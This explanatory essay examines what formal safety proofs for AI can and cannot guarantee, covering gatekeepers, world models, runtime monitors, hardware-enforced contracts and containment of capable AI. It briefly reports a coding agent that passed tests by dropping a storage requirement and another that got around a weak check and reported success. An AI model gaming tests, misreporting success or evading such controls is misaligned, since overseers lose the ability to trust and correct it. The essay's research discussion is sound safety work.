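# The Limits of Provable AI Safety: Actors Outside the Guarantee and Superhuman Search for Edge Cases

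## What a safety proof covers and what it leaves out

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program, chip or other system meets a precisely stated requirement. An engineer writes the requirement in a formal language, describes the system in the same language, and derives the requirement from the description in steps small enough for a computer to check. Several AI researchers want to use such proofs to make powerful AI safe, by letting an AI act only where a proof has ruled out specified harms. Others think the proofs would miss most of what people fear from AI. The disagreement is largely about two limits. A proof covers one system, and someone who wants to do harm can use another. A proof also depends on a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, and a very capable AI might find an error in that description before its designers do.

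Testing checks only the inputs someone tries, while a proof covers every input that satisfies its assumptions. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Compressing a file and then decompressing it should return the same file. Even after a million successful trials, the next file could come back damaged, but the lean-zip proof rules that out for every file.

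Proofs about real software used to be rare because they took experts years, but that is changing fast. Anthropic (2026), in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, the proofs cover only 239 entry points into those libraries and inputs under 64 megabytes, and they apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

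All of that is ordinary code, and less can be proved about AI systems themselves. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), formal verification provides "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but the methods available in mid-2025 could not yet give strong assurance about the behavior of frontier systems, the most capable AI models. The leading proposals therefore apply the proof outside the AI, at the point where its output would affect the world.

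### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of proposals and set out its three components. The simple example of a heated tank of liquid shows what each component does.

A controller reads the temperature of the liquid in a heated tank once a second and turns off the heater whenever the reading is 76°C or more. The safety specification is the precise statement of what the system must always or never do. Here, the liquid must stay below 80°C. The world model is the mathematical description of the surroundings on which the proof relies. In this example, its assumptions are that the sensor errs by at most 1°C, the tank warms by at most 2°C a second, warming stops when the heater is off, and the liquid starts out cold. The verifier is the program that checks a proof that the controller meets the specification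 when those assumptions hold.

Without a world model, a proof about the controller's code can only cover inputs and outputs, such as "whenever the reading is 76 or more, the controller sends the off signal". People standing beside the tank care about its temperature, and proving anything about that also requires an account of how heaters and liquids behave. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore distinguish specifications over outputs from specifications over outcomes.

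Under their Definition 3.1, a system is "guaranteed safe" when these three components produce a quantitative guarantee for it that meets three conditions. The specification has to express how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to show that the AI satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. And the world model should include every future effect of the AI and its environment that bears on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. A quantitative guarantee can be a proof that a violation is impossible or a proved upper limit on its probability. Where neither is available, it can be an estimate that provably converges on the right answer as computing time grows.

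An appendix puts the same thing in symbols:

- A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns the next action, possibly at random.
- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The modeller uses a set, instead of a single distribution, to leave open what nobody knows.
- A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1.
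- A verifier V computes or estimates that number.

The system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. For the tank, π is the cut-off rule, m is the list of assumptions, and ψ(π, m) can be 1 if the temperature stays below 80°C in every scenario that m allows, and 0 otherwise.

People can rely on a safety proof without understanding how the AI works inside. If a neural network replaces the cut-off rule and plans the heating, a gatekeeper can stand between the network and the heater. A gatekeeper is a trusted component that lets an AI's output take effect only if its safety proof checks. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, stress that proofs are much harder to find than to check. Finding one can mean searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length, while a complete checker for the MetaMath proof system takes 300 lines of Python. An untrusted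 AI can therefore do the searching, and people need to trust only the checker, the specification and the world model.

### The proof, and what follows from it

A short proof shows that the tank's true temperature is below 79°C at every reading and stays below 79°C until the next reading.

The liquid starts cold, so the claim holds at the first reading. At any later reading where the temperature is still below 79°C, there are two cases. If the sensor shows 76°C or more, the controller cuts the heater and the liquid stops warming. If the sensor shows less than 76°C, the liquid is below 77°C, because the sensor errs by at most 1°C, and a second of heating adds at most 2°C. In both cases the temperature is still below 79°C at the next reading. The same reasoning applies to every reading after that, so the liquid never reaches 79°C, let alone 80°C.

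The bound is 76 + 1 + 2 = 79, which leaves one degree to spare. That degree is useful because the proof assumes the heater goes off at the instant of the reading, and a real switch takes time. If the switch takes less than half a second, the tank warms by less than one more degree and still meets the requirement. If it takes two seconds, the proof no longer shows that the tank meets the requirement, although every line of it is still correct.

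All such guarantees have the form "if the assumptions A hold, the system S never violates the property P." When A is false, the conditional is still true, but nothing follows from it about P, so the tank may or may not overheat. Nor does anything follow about a system other than S, even one in the same room. The formula ψ(π, m) applies to a policy and a model, not to the actual tank.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to extend a guarantee about a model to the real world. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step and the proof covers n steps, the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a tank with one step per second and a one-in-a-million chance of model error at each step, this lower bound is about 92 per cent over a day and practically zero over a year. A low bound doesn't mean the tank is in danger, but after a few weeks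 the bound is too low to be useful. The calculation also assumes that model errors are accidental. An error rate measured when nobody is attacking the system doesn't predict the rate when somebody is trying to make the model wrong, which is why security engineers prove their results against a stated adversary class, a set of attackers defined by what they can do.

### The trusted base

A proof about a real system depends on a long list of assumptions. Engineers use the term "trusted base" for the hardware, software and assumptions that must be right for the proof to apply. One of the most thoroughly verified programs is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). Its developers have proved that the compiled kernel does what its specification describes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users must still take on trust: about 340 lines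 of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of startup code, and hardware that works to specification, stays within its operating conditions and has not been tampered with. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the formal model, which leaves out timing (what an attacker can infer from how long an operation takes).

The trusted base also includes the proof checker. The seL4 developers worry about it much less than about the hardware, which seems right for a small, well-used checker. But Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept a proof of something false (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, from the mathematics blog Xena, 2026).

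A commoner trouble is a correct proof of the wrong statement. Formal proofs, the developers of seL4 warn, establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Xena gives a two-line example: a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. It looks right. But Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That slip is harmless in the end, because no proof of a false statement will compile. A slip that leaves the statement true but weaker than intended is worse, since the proof goes through and everyone relaxes. Of the 290 recent OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not even state the paper's main result. (OpenAI never said that it did.)

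A safety specification can leave out something the system needs to do. A heater controller can satisfy "stay below 80°C" by never switching the heater on. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and still passed every test. A proof based on the same incomplete requirements would not have revealed the problem either.

### Outside actors and edge cases

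Suppose now that the proof is correct, the checker is sound and 80°C is the right limit. A tank can still overheat.

Somebody may heat a second tank that has no controller. The theorem about the first tank is still true and its assumptions still hold, but it does not apply to the second tank. An outside actor is a person, organisation or AI that causes harm through a system the guarantee does not cover.

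Somebody may also hold an ice pack to the first tank's sensor. If the reading drops 10°C below the true temperature, the controller leaves the heater on until the liquid has reached at least 86°C. Even if nobody interferes, the liquid may begin a chemical reaction at 70°C that the modeller left out, so that the temperature keeps rising after the controller cuts the heater on time. The ice pack and the reaction both create an edge case, meaning a situation that can occur in reality, that the world model or the specification describes wrongly or not at all, and in which the guarantee can fail. Both count as edge cases, whether or not anyone intended harm, because the harm comes through the covered tank and results from a false assumption.

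Engineers can address edge cases they have thought of. They can add the reaction's heat to the model, which brings it closer to a sound over-approximation, a model that allows everything the real tank can do and possibly more. They can also fit a runtime monitor, a component that compares observations with the world model and triggers a fallback when they disagree. A monitor would catch a temperature that climbs while the heater is off, because that contradicts the model. The ice pack is harder to catch, because a monitor that relies only on the chilled sensor may not detect a disagreement. A second sensor would help, unless someone chills that one too.

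Misuse is a separate problem from outside actors, though people often confuse the two. An operator who enters a target of 95°C is misusing the covered tank, but the controller still cuts the heater at 76°C because the proof holds for every command. Tegmark and Omohundro argue similarly that no malicious user can make an AI system cause harm that it provably cannot cause. This protection covers only the harms in the specification, so an operator who keeps the tank at a steady 70°C to brew a poison violates nothing. Someone could fix that, at least in principle, by writing a better specification.

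A specification for the first tank, however well written, doesn't stop anyone from heating the second. Somebody has to give the second tank its own guarantee or keep it out of the wrong hands, and a theorem can't do either. Proponents of provable safety acknowledge this. Dalrymple and colleagues write that solving the technical problems is not enough unless the solutions are put into practice globally, and Tegmark and Omohundro observe that people with malicious intent can already run open AI models on whatever hardware they can get. The two gaps can also make each other worse. If the second tank catches fire next to the first, it becomes a source of heat that the first tank's world model doesn't include.

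Researchers disagree about how much these limits reduce the value of a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that proof is the only path to controllable AI, since no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and that powerful hardware everywhere should run only code that comes with a proof. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends guarantees as an engineering solution for AI within a stated range of capability, below the point where it could discover and exploit new physical principles. It does not present them as a cure for all AI risk. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, and Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, value verified software but argue that proofs do little about the most serious dangers from AI, because no formal model fully matches the physical world.

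## The case that only proof can restrain a more intelligent adversary

Most ways of restraining a dangerous agent work less well the more intelligent the agent is. For example, a skilled liar may fool a guard who would catch an ordinary one. In 2023, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who founded Beneficial AI Research, proposed mathematical proof as a restraint that would work at every level of intelligence. They argued that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible.

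### Accidents and attacks

Suppose a program takes a 64-bit number as input and misbehaves on exactly one of the 18 quintillion possible values. An engineer who tests a billion values at random has about one chance in 18 billion of finding the bad one. If users also supply their inputs at random, they will almost never hit it either, so the flaw hardly matters. But an attacker who can read the code may find the bad value directly, and then a billion successful tests offer no protection. Tegmark (2023) argued in *Provably Safe AI*, a December 2023 talk, that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent adversary and that the harm has to be impossible.

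A proof covers every value, including the one that causes a failure. It is also hard to fake. An adversary can fabricate evidence that a system is safe or manipulate the people who judge it, but a sound checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it.

Checking a proof takes little computation, so an untrusted AI can do the searching. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at finding proofs, partly because long proofs can be split into lemmas. If a proof is 100 binary symbols long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰. If it is split into two lemmas of 50 symbols each, each search covers 2⁵⁰ candidates, for a total of about 2 × 10¹⁵.

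That forecast has held up well. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, which Tegmark co-wrote, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code together with a proof. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. Results from 2026 are higher. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), AI agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100 of 100 Lean verification tasks, although the perfect score drops to 89 if proofs that rely on axioms outside the permitted list are excluded. *Eureka* (2026) lists four agent systems that each prove at least 84.7 per cent of another benchmark, VERINA.

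Specifications have not become reliable as quickly. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and formally verified. Some defects survived proof, including an encoder that worked for only one set of parameters and a transposed key derivation that met every proof obligation. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep writing the specifications, with AI help, and so far that work looks harder to hand over to AI than proving does.

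### From code to contracts

Their design has four layers. The bottom one is proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. The idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Producing such code involves finding an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing it and proving that it complies.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect, more controversially by their own admission, that the powerful code people deploy will generally not be a neural network. Networks are good at learning because a small change in their internal numbers changes the output smoothly, so training can improve them step by step. After training, an ordinary program could do the same work, and it would be much easier to prove things about. People would therefore train a network and then extract what it had learned. The network could write out its own knowledge as code,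 or a second AI could analyze the network's mechanisms and translate them into code.

Tegmark and Omohundro worry that the first route may require human-level AI, and some researchers think that would be too late. Tegmark (2025) was more hopeful in *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk with the same title. He conjectured, without giving measurements, that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted. If so, superintelligence might be easier to control in this way than today's models.

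The next layer is provably compliant hardware, which provably meets a formal specification. The simplest example is a lock that opens if and only if someone inserts the right key. The most important example is a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, built to run only proof-carrying code that meets the chip's specification. Software could not override the chip's limits. The operating system could keep a record of the proofs it had checked, so each program would need checking only once.

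Provable contracts sit above the hardware and control physical actions. Omohundro's 2025 essay *Regulating AGI* describes them as gatekeepers that can run on secure hardware. For the heated tank, the contract would sit in the relay that powers the heater, and the relay would close only for a heating schedule with a valid proof that the liquid stays below 80°C. A thief who opened the relay's case would set off sensors that erase its cryptographic keys.

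Provable meta-contracts constrain how people create and modify other contracts, including who may change the temperature in a contract from 80 to 90. One could require signatures from three of the plant's five engineers, or compliance with local law. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the highest-level meta-contract might encode basic human values, though these are much harder to write down than a temperature.

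They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the GPUs that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and the supply chains those factories need.

### Stopping misuse through hardware

The same design should restrain people as well as AIs. A proof already binds whoever operates the covered system, and the hardware is meant to reach people who use other systems. A user who downloads an open model still needs a chip to run it, and under this scheme every sufficiently powerful chip would run only code with a proof of compliance. No one could then use a powerful system outside the guarantee.

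Tegmark and Omohundro consider a case in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it by drone. They would require proofs for the design software, the GPUs, the chip factories, the DNA synthesis machines and the drones, so that the plot would fail if any one of these requirements held. They compare this to drug approval, where a company must satisfy a regulator before selling a drug, except that hardware would enforce the requirements. A regulator could also make chips depend on a steady supply of digital tokens, and shut down an AI by withholding them.

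All this depends on near-universal adoption, which is a political problem as much as a technical one. The design also relies on neural networks for learning, and these can't carry proofs of their own good behavior, yet training them takes the most powerful chips. Exempting those chips would leave the most capable and least understood systems outside the rule. Without an exemption, the training software has to come with a proof that nothing can leave the training run except through the checker. The 2023 paper leaves this unresolved.

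By 2025 Omohundro was putting more weight on restricting what AIs can do. He acknowledged in the essay that people with untracked computers can run and modify whatever models they like. But the harm generally comes from what a model does in the physical and social world, so drone makers, robot makers and social media sites could refuse access to any AI without a verified record of its origin.

### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

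The case so far shows that proof would be a good restraint. Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that it is probably the only one, using a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1929.

Let T be a set of axioms in first-order logic (the logic of "for every object" and "there is an object"), and let φ be a sentence in the same language. A model of T is any structure in which all the axioms are true, which is a different sense of "model" from "world model". Gödel's completeness theorem is that if φ is true in every model of T, then φ has a proof from T. Equivalently, if φ has no proof from T, it is false in at least one model of T.

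Now let T describe a computer and let φ be "this computer never enters an unsafe state". Tegmark and Omohundro reason that, because even the largest computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there "*must*" be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find one.

The completeness theorem alone doesn't support this conclusion, because the model in which φ is false may not describe the actual computer. For example, a program with unlimited memory could check every possible proof from T in turn and open a valve if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the valve never opens. But if T also includes basic arithmetic, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that T cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the valve stays shut. By the completeness theorem, T then has a model in which the valve opens, but only at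 a step whose number is larger than every ordinary natural number. No real program reaches such a step. The system is therefore safe and has no flaw for an attacker to find, even though T cannot prove its safety.

The remark about finitely many states makes the argument work without any appeal to Gödel. A checker can list the states in which the machine can begin, add every state reachable in one step from those on the list, and repeat until nothing new appears. With N states this takes fewer than N rounds. If an unsafe state turns up, the steps that led there are a violating run. If none does, the list is itself a proof of safety, because it contains the starting states, no step leads out of it, and nothing on it is unsafe.

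For example, in a simplified tank, temperatures are whole degrees, the liquid starts at 20°C and never cools below that, and the other assumptions are as before. At a true 76°C the sensor may read 75, so the heater can stay on and the liquid can reach 78°C. At 77°C the sensor reads at least 76, so the heater goes off. The list is therefore every whole number from 20 to 78. A reader can check by hand that none of the 59 entries leads to 79 or above.

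Tegmark and Omohundro are right that either a proof or a violating run exists for one fixed, finite machine, but it is less clear how much this helps. A single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so listing them is hopeless. There is often a shortcut, such as the short argument for the original tank, but one is not guaranteed. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that checking one finite system is always possible in principle but intractable in the worst case. The result also does not extend from one finite system to all of them at once. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list exactly those first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

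Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence that none exists. If a team runs out of time searching for one, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe but have a very long proof.

An attacker also has to solve a search problem. Suppose a lock opens when someone enters a secret 256-bit key. A stranger could guess the key by luck, so the claim that no stranger can ever open the lock is false and can't be proved. The lock may still be excellent, because a random guess has only about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of being right. Engineers can prove that the lock opens only for the right key, but that proof doesn't cover how a visitor got the key.

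Cryptographers deal with this by proving that anyone who could break the lock in a feasible amount of time could also solve a problem widely believed to be hard. Nobody has proved that such problems are hard. Omohundro acknowledged in 2024 that cryptographers simply add this belief to their axioms, and that systems proved secure in this way may be insecure if it is false. Some methods avoid the assumption but are less convenient. This affects the whole design because provable contracts rely on digital signatures and secret keys. Breaking those is infeasible if an unproved assumption is true, rather than provably impossible.

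Finally, the choice between a proof and a violating run applies to the formal description of the machine. If the description leaves something out, the real machine can enter a state that isn't among the description's reachable states, even if all of those are safe. The opposite error can occur with a sound over-approximation, which deliberately allows more than the real system can do. A proof may then fail because of a violating run that could never happen, even when the real system is safe.

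### Building systems that people can verify

Critics often object that Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out this kind of verification. The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Omohundro replied in 2024 that nobody needs to verify every program, because engineers can choose to build systems they can prove safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, makes the same point by noting that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

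The reply is sound, and Omohundro gave a practical example. Some components run for an unpredictable time, such as a planner that searches for the cheapest way to heat the tank. Engineers can give the search a time limit and a safe fallback, so that the heater turns off if no plan arrives within half a second. They can then prove how long the whole system takes to respond, even though they still can't predict the search.

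Gumbau Mezquita is much more pessimistic, concluding that nobody can certify lasting safety for an AI that keeps changing itself. The theorem behind this is about an algorithm that must judge in advance, and correctly in every case, whether the next change will preserve safety. A gatekeeper has an easier task because it can require a new proof for each change and block any change that lacks one, though some harmless improvements will never get through. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code among the methods that give something up in return for a guarantee. That seems fair, but losing some harmless improvements does not make the guarantee impossible.

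Omohundro expects formal proofs to require modest extra work. A competent engineer already has an argument for why a design works, and formal versions of such arguments tend to be only four to ten times as long as informal ones. This is encouraging for heaters and operating systems, but nobody has an informal argument for why a large trained network works. That is a good reason to require proof at the gate rather than try to prove things about the network itself.

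The replies also narrowed the aim. Dickson had objected that nobody can prove how an AI will affect the physical world. Omohundro responded that the aim was to build infrastructure that AIs cannot break into, with software free of security holes and hardware that leaks no secrets to a specified class of adversaries. For some time, engineers would have to combine proved parts in unproved ways, and each unproved aspect could be a weakness.

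In early 2025, Omohundro responded to the talk in which Hatfield-Dodds had called formal verification overrated. Omohundro argued that a complex system without a safety proof is very likely to be unsafe and that powerful AIs will find its flaws, though he didn't claim that proof makes safety easy. This claim is weaker than the one based on Gödel's theorem, but it is better because it doesn't require every unproved system to have a flaw, and people can investigate how often such systems do.

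### "Governable AI" and its assumptions

In a 2025 essay, Omohundro concedes that the hardware which checks the proofs "must still be secure". *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on that hardware and claims a guarantee against an AI that has "infinite intelligence" and the worst possible intentions, and knows the full design and source code of everything around it.

They put a rule enforcement module between the AI and the machinery it controls. In their example of a self-driving car, the AI sends steering and braking commands to the module, which checks them against a set of rules and passes on only those that comply. If a command breaks a rule, the module replaces it with a safe alternative or does nothing. The AI doesn't have to supply proofs, because the rules are simple enough to check directly.

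The rest of the design protects the module and its rules from tampering. Officials sign both on offline computers, using private keys that never leave a special chip. When the car starts, it computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It loads the file only if the hash matches the signature.

The formal proof rests on six stated assumptions:

- The AI and the critical system run on physically separate devices.
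- The AI attacks only through software and networks. Physical attacks, such as a robot that solders its own connection to the brakes, are out of scope.
- People can write rules that are good enough for current and near-future risks.
- Each public key matches exactly one private key.
- Checking a signature exactly reverses the act of signing.
- No two different files have the same hash.

The proof also assumes that engineers built the module to do exactly what its description requires. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues argue that careful testing and formal verification make this possible.

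The safety of the commands comes from the third assumption, which is that some rule set q exists such that, for every command c and every state s, the corrected command rectify(c, q, s) is acceptable in s. The theorem's conclusion is that the command leaving the module is acceptable in s. The proof adds a useful guarantee that the module and rules in use are the ones that people signed.

The last assumption is false as written. A 256-bit hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values and there are more possible files than that, so some files must share a hash. Wang and colleagues disregard such collisions as too improbable ever to occur. That is reasonable for accidental collisions, but an attacker looks for them on purpose, and the car is protected because nobody knows a feasible way to find them.

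They also maintain that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break the cryptography only by trying every key. For a 256-bit key, they calculate, this would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years even if everyone on Earth contributed a 128-core processor. This argument treats infinite intelligence as complete knowledge combined with limited computing power. But nobody has proved that there are no shortcuts, and some are already known for RSA, one of the signature methods they list. RSA keys are 3,072 bits long because factoring methods are much faster than exhaustive search. A large enough quantum computer would break all three signature methods on their list.

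The experiments test a more modest claim. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, planned routes across grids of up to seven by seven squares. It succeeded on its own 90 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 10 per cent on the largest. It succeeded every time when a module rejected illegal moves and prompted it to try again. Separate tests confirmed that the computer would not load an altered module and that other programs could not reach the controls.

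None of this would prevent the heated tank failures described earlier. Holding an ice pack to the sensor is a physical attack, which the second assumption excludes. The unexpected chemical reaction at 70°C would mean the rules were not good enough, which the third assumption excludes.

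## The case for guarantees within a stated range of capability

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a better theory of how structures carry loads, the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues use these figures to argue for quantitative guarantees in AI, and the comparison suits a modest guarantee, one that holds within stated limits. Engineers could use the new theory to work out what loads a bridge would bear. That was useful even though a large enough earthquake could still bring the bridge down.

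David Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, who co-wrote that paper, have each directed Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed building a gatekeeper for at least one narrow job, such as balancing an electricity grid. An AI behind the gatekeeper would have to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. The programme has since changed direction, as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains, but the argument for a limited guarantee doesn't depend on the programme's direction.

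### Which AI and which uses

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* specifies the range of AI capability the approach is for. At the lower end, the AI is more capable than systems that could already greatly help rogue actors cause large-scale harm. At the upper end, it is "not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles in silico", that is, by computation alone.

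AI in this range might manipulate the people who talk to it, copy itself onto other computers like malware, or do research that improves its own abilities. Ammann expects testing and current training methods to be inadequate for such systems. The plan is to contain them and still get useful work out of them, without trying to change their goals.

The range has an upper limit because the proof relies on a world model, which can include only the physical effects that someone knows about. An AI that discovered a new effect could act through a channel that the model omits, and the proof would not cover the result.

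Containment also means limiting what the AI can communicate. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that an answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI could then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Many practical tasks have more than one good answer, so a weaker version limits how much information the AI can convey by choosing among them. With 1,024 acceptable heating schedules, for example, the choice could carry up to 10 bits.

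Ammann thinks the approach works best in fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate. Suitable uses include:

- managing electricity grids, supply chains, and research and development;
- verifying hardware, and replacing existing software with verified versions;
- securing power, water and transport systems;
- combining DNA screening with automated production of antibodies.

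The approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. It also works poorly for problems that depend on what particular people do, unless individual actions average out. For example, if each of a million households independently has a one-in-ten chance of boiling a kettle, about 100,000 kettles will be on, give or take a few hundred, and a grid operator doesn't need to know which households are using them. The average is less reliable when households don't act independently, such as when many people boil kettles at half-time in a televised football match.

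Dalrymple sets similar criteria for an early demonstration. Scientists should already understand the phenomenon and be able to predict it in principle, so that the difficulty comes mainly from the number of parts involved. But the proponents have not settled exactly where the approach stops being suitable. The 2024 thesis includes weather prediction among its candidate areas, although weather is chaotic. Dalrymple and colleagues give medical diagnosis and household robots as examples, although a household robot has to deal with individual people.

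### Accurate without being exact

Dickson doubted that a formal model could match the world, and also objected that a guarantee would need detailed data about the world's initial state. Ammann accepts that models simplify, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that the temperature will stay below 50°C without predicting the exact temperature.

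Suppose the heated tank warms by between 1.2 and 1.8°C a second, depending on how full it is. An engineer could put the average, 1.5°C, into the world model, but that figure would usually be wrong, whereas "at most 2°C" is less precise but always true. A model with this upper bound is a sound over-approximation, so if nothing it allows takes the liquid to 80°C, the real tank can't reach 80°C.

The assumed maximum warming rate can be quite imprecise. The proof works for any rate up to 3°C a second, because 76 + 1 + 3 = 80, so the engineer can choose any figure from 1.8 to 3. Below 1.8, the model is unsound, and a proof based on it may be wrong about the real tank. Above 3, the proof fails even though the tank is safe.

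The proof doesn't need an exact starting temperature either. If the liquid heats up by at most 2°C a second, it is enough that it starts below 79°C.

Whether the model is sound still depends on the actual tank. If nobody has run the tank nearly empty, and it warms by 4°C a second in that state, the liquid could get close to 81°C despite the proof. An over-approximation protects against imprecision within the limits the engineer chose, but the engineer has to get those limits right.

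Ammann's most ambitious example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is proving that a virus can't infect people. This might be much easier than predicting exactly how ill the virus would make someone, which is infeasible. A verifier would pair each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. Because the check is conservative, it would also block some helpful gene therapies. Ammann acknowledges that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. It would also be sound only if the virus had no other way into a cell. Omohundro, in a comment on the same essay, prefers a cruder over-approximation in which a DNA synthesis machine makes only sequences on an approved list.

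### Probability and nondeterminism

A modeller can express uncertainty in a world model by assigning a probability to each possible outcome. The modeller can also use nondeterminism, which means listing the possible outcomes without probabilities, and the verifier then has to check every one.

Suppose another tank overheats only if its sensor reads low three times in a row. If each reading has a 1 per cent chance of being low, independently of the others, the chance that the next three are all low is one in a million. A nondeterministic model allows each reading to be low or not, so three low readings in a row are possible and the tank can't be proved safe. This caution is warranted if a fault keeps the sensor low or somebody holds an ice pack to it, because the readings are then no longer independent and the one-in-a-million figure is badly wrong.

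The two can be combined, which is why a world model in the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues returns a set of probability distributions. The modeller might know only that the chance of a low reading is never more than 2 per cent, whatever has happened before. The verifier can then use the worst case to calculate that the chance of the next three readings all being low is at most 0.02³, or 8 in a million.

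Dalrymple argues that models need nondeterminism because some sets of possibilities have no natural probabilities. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann still aims for a framework that handles both nondeterministic and probabilistic uncertainty.

Human behavior is the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They would instead list a set of possible behaviors for each person and require the proof to hold for all of them. This is cautious, but it may prove too little. A list of everything a tank operator could physically do includes smashing the controller, which makes the proof impossible. If the modeller leaves that out, the guarantee depends on nobody doing it.

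### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

- **Level 0:** There is no world model. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI's training data and design.
- **Level 1:** The model is a trained black-box simulator. It might predict the tank's temperature well, but nobody can read its reasons.
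- **Level 2:** A machine-learned system generates causal models with probabilities. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that scientists have proposed.
- **Level 3:** Human experts have fully audited the causal models, which AI may have helped to write.
- **Level 4:** The model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics.
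- **Level 5:** There is no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

Dalrymple aimed the programme at Levels 2 to 4. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker model of the people around it.

A higher level is not always more useful. A rule about when the controller sends its off signal can be a Level 5 specification, because it holds however the liquid behaves, but it guarantees nothing about the temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues also place models that engineers build by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. That seems generous, since a hand-built model isn't necessarily derived from physics.

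Level 4 would require an immense amount of computation. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because a molecule's toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. The specification would have to keep the system within conditions where physicists know their theories are accurate.

A world model may be easier to understand than the AI it constrains, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. People may therefore be able to audit the world model even if they can't interpret the AI.

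Another reason for optimism, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself need to predict the world well. If such an AI is possible, good enough world models should be possible too. But the AI's model might be hidden in a neural network's weights, where nobody can read it. It might also be accurate only about the plans the AI intends to carry out, while a verifier needs a model that is sound for every plan it might approve.

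### Monitors, short proofs and backup controllers

A world model may turn out to be wrong after people have started relying on it, so the proponents want runtime monitors as a second line of defence. For example, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a table-tennis robot whose designers used three extra springs to approximate the soft rubber on its bat. The approximation worked well in play, but no one had proved a limit on its error. A monitor could detect when the real ball departed from the predictions and switch to a backup controller.

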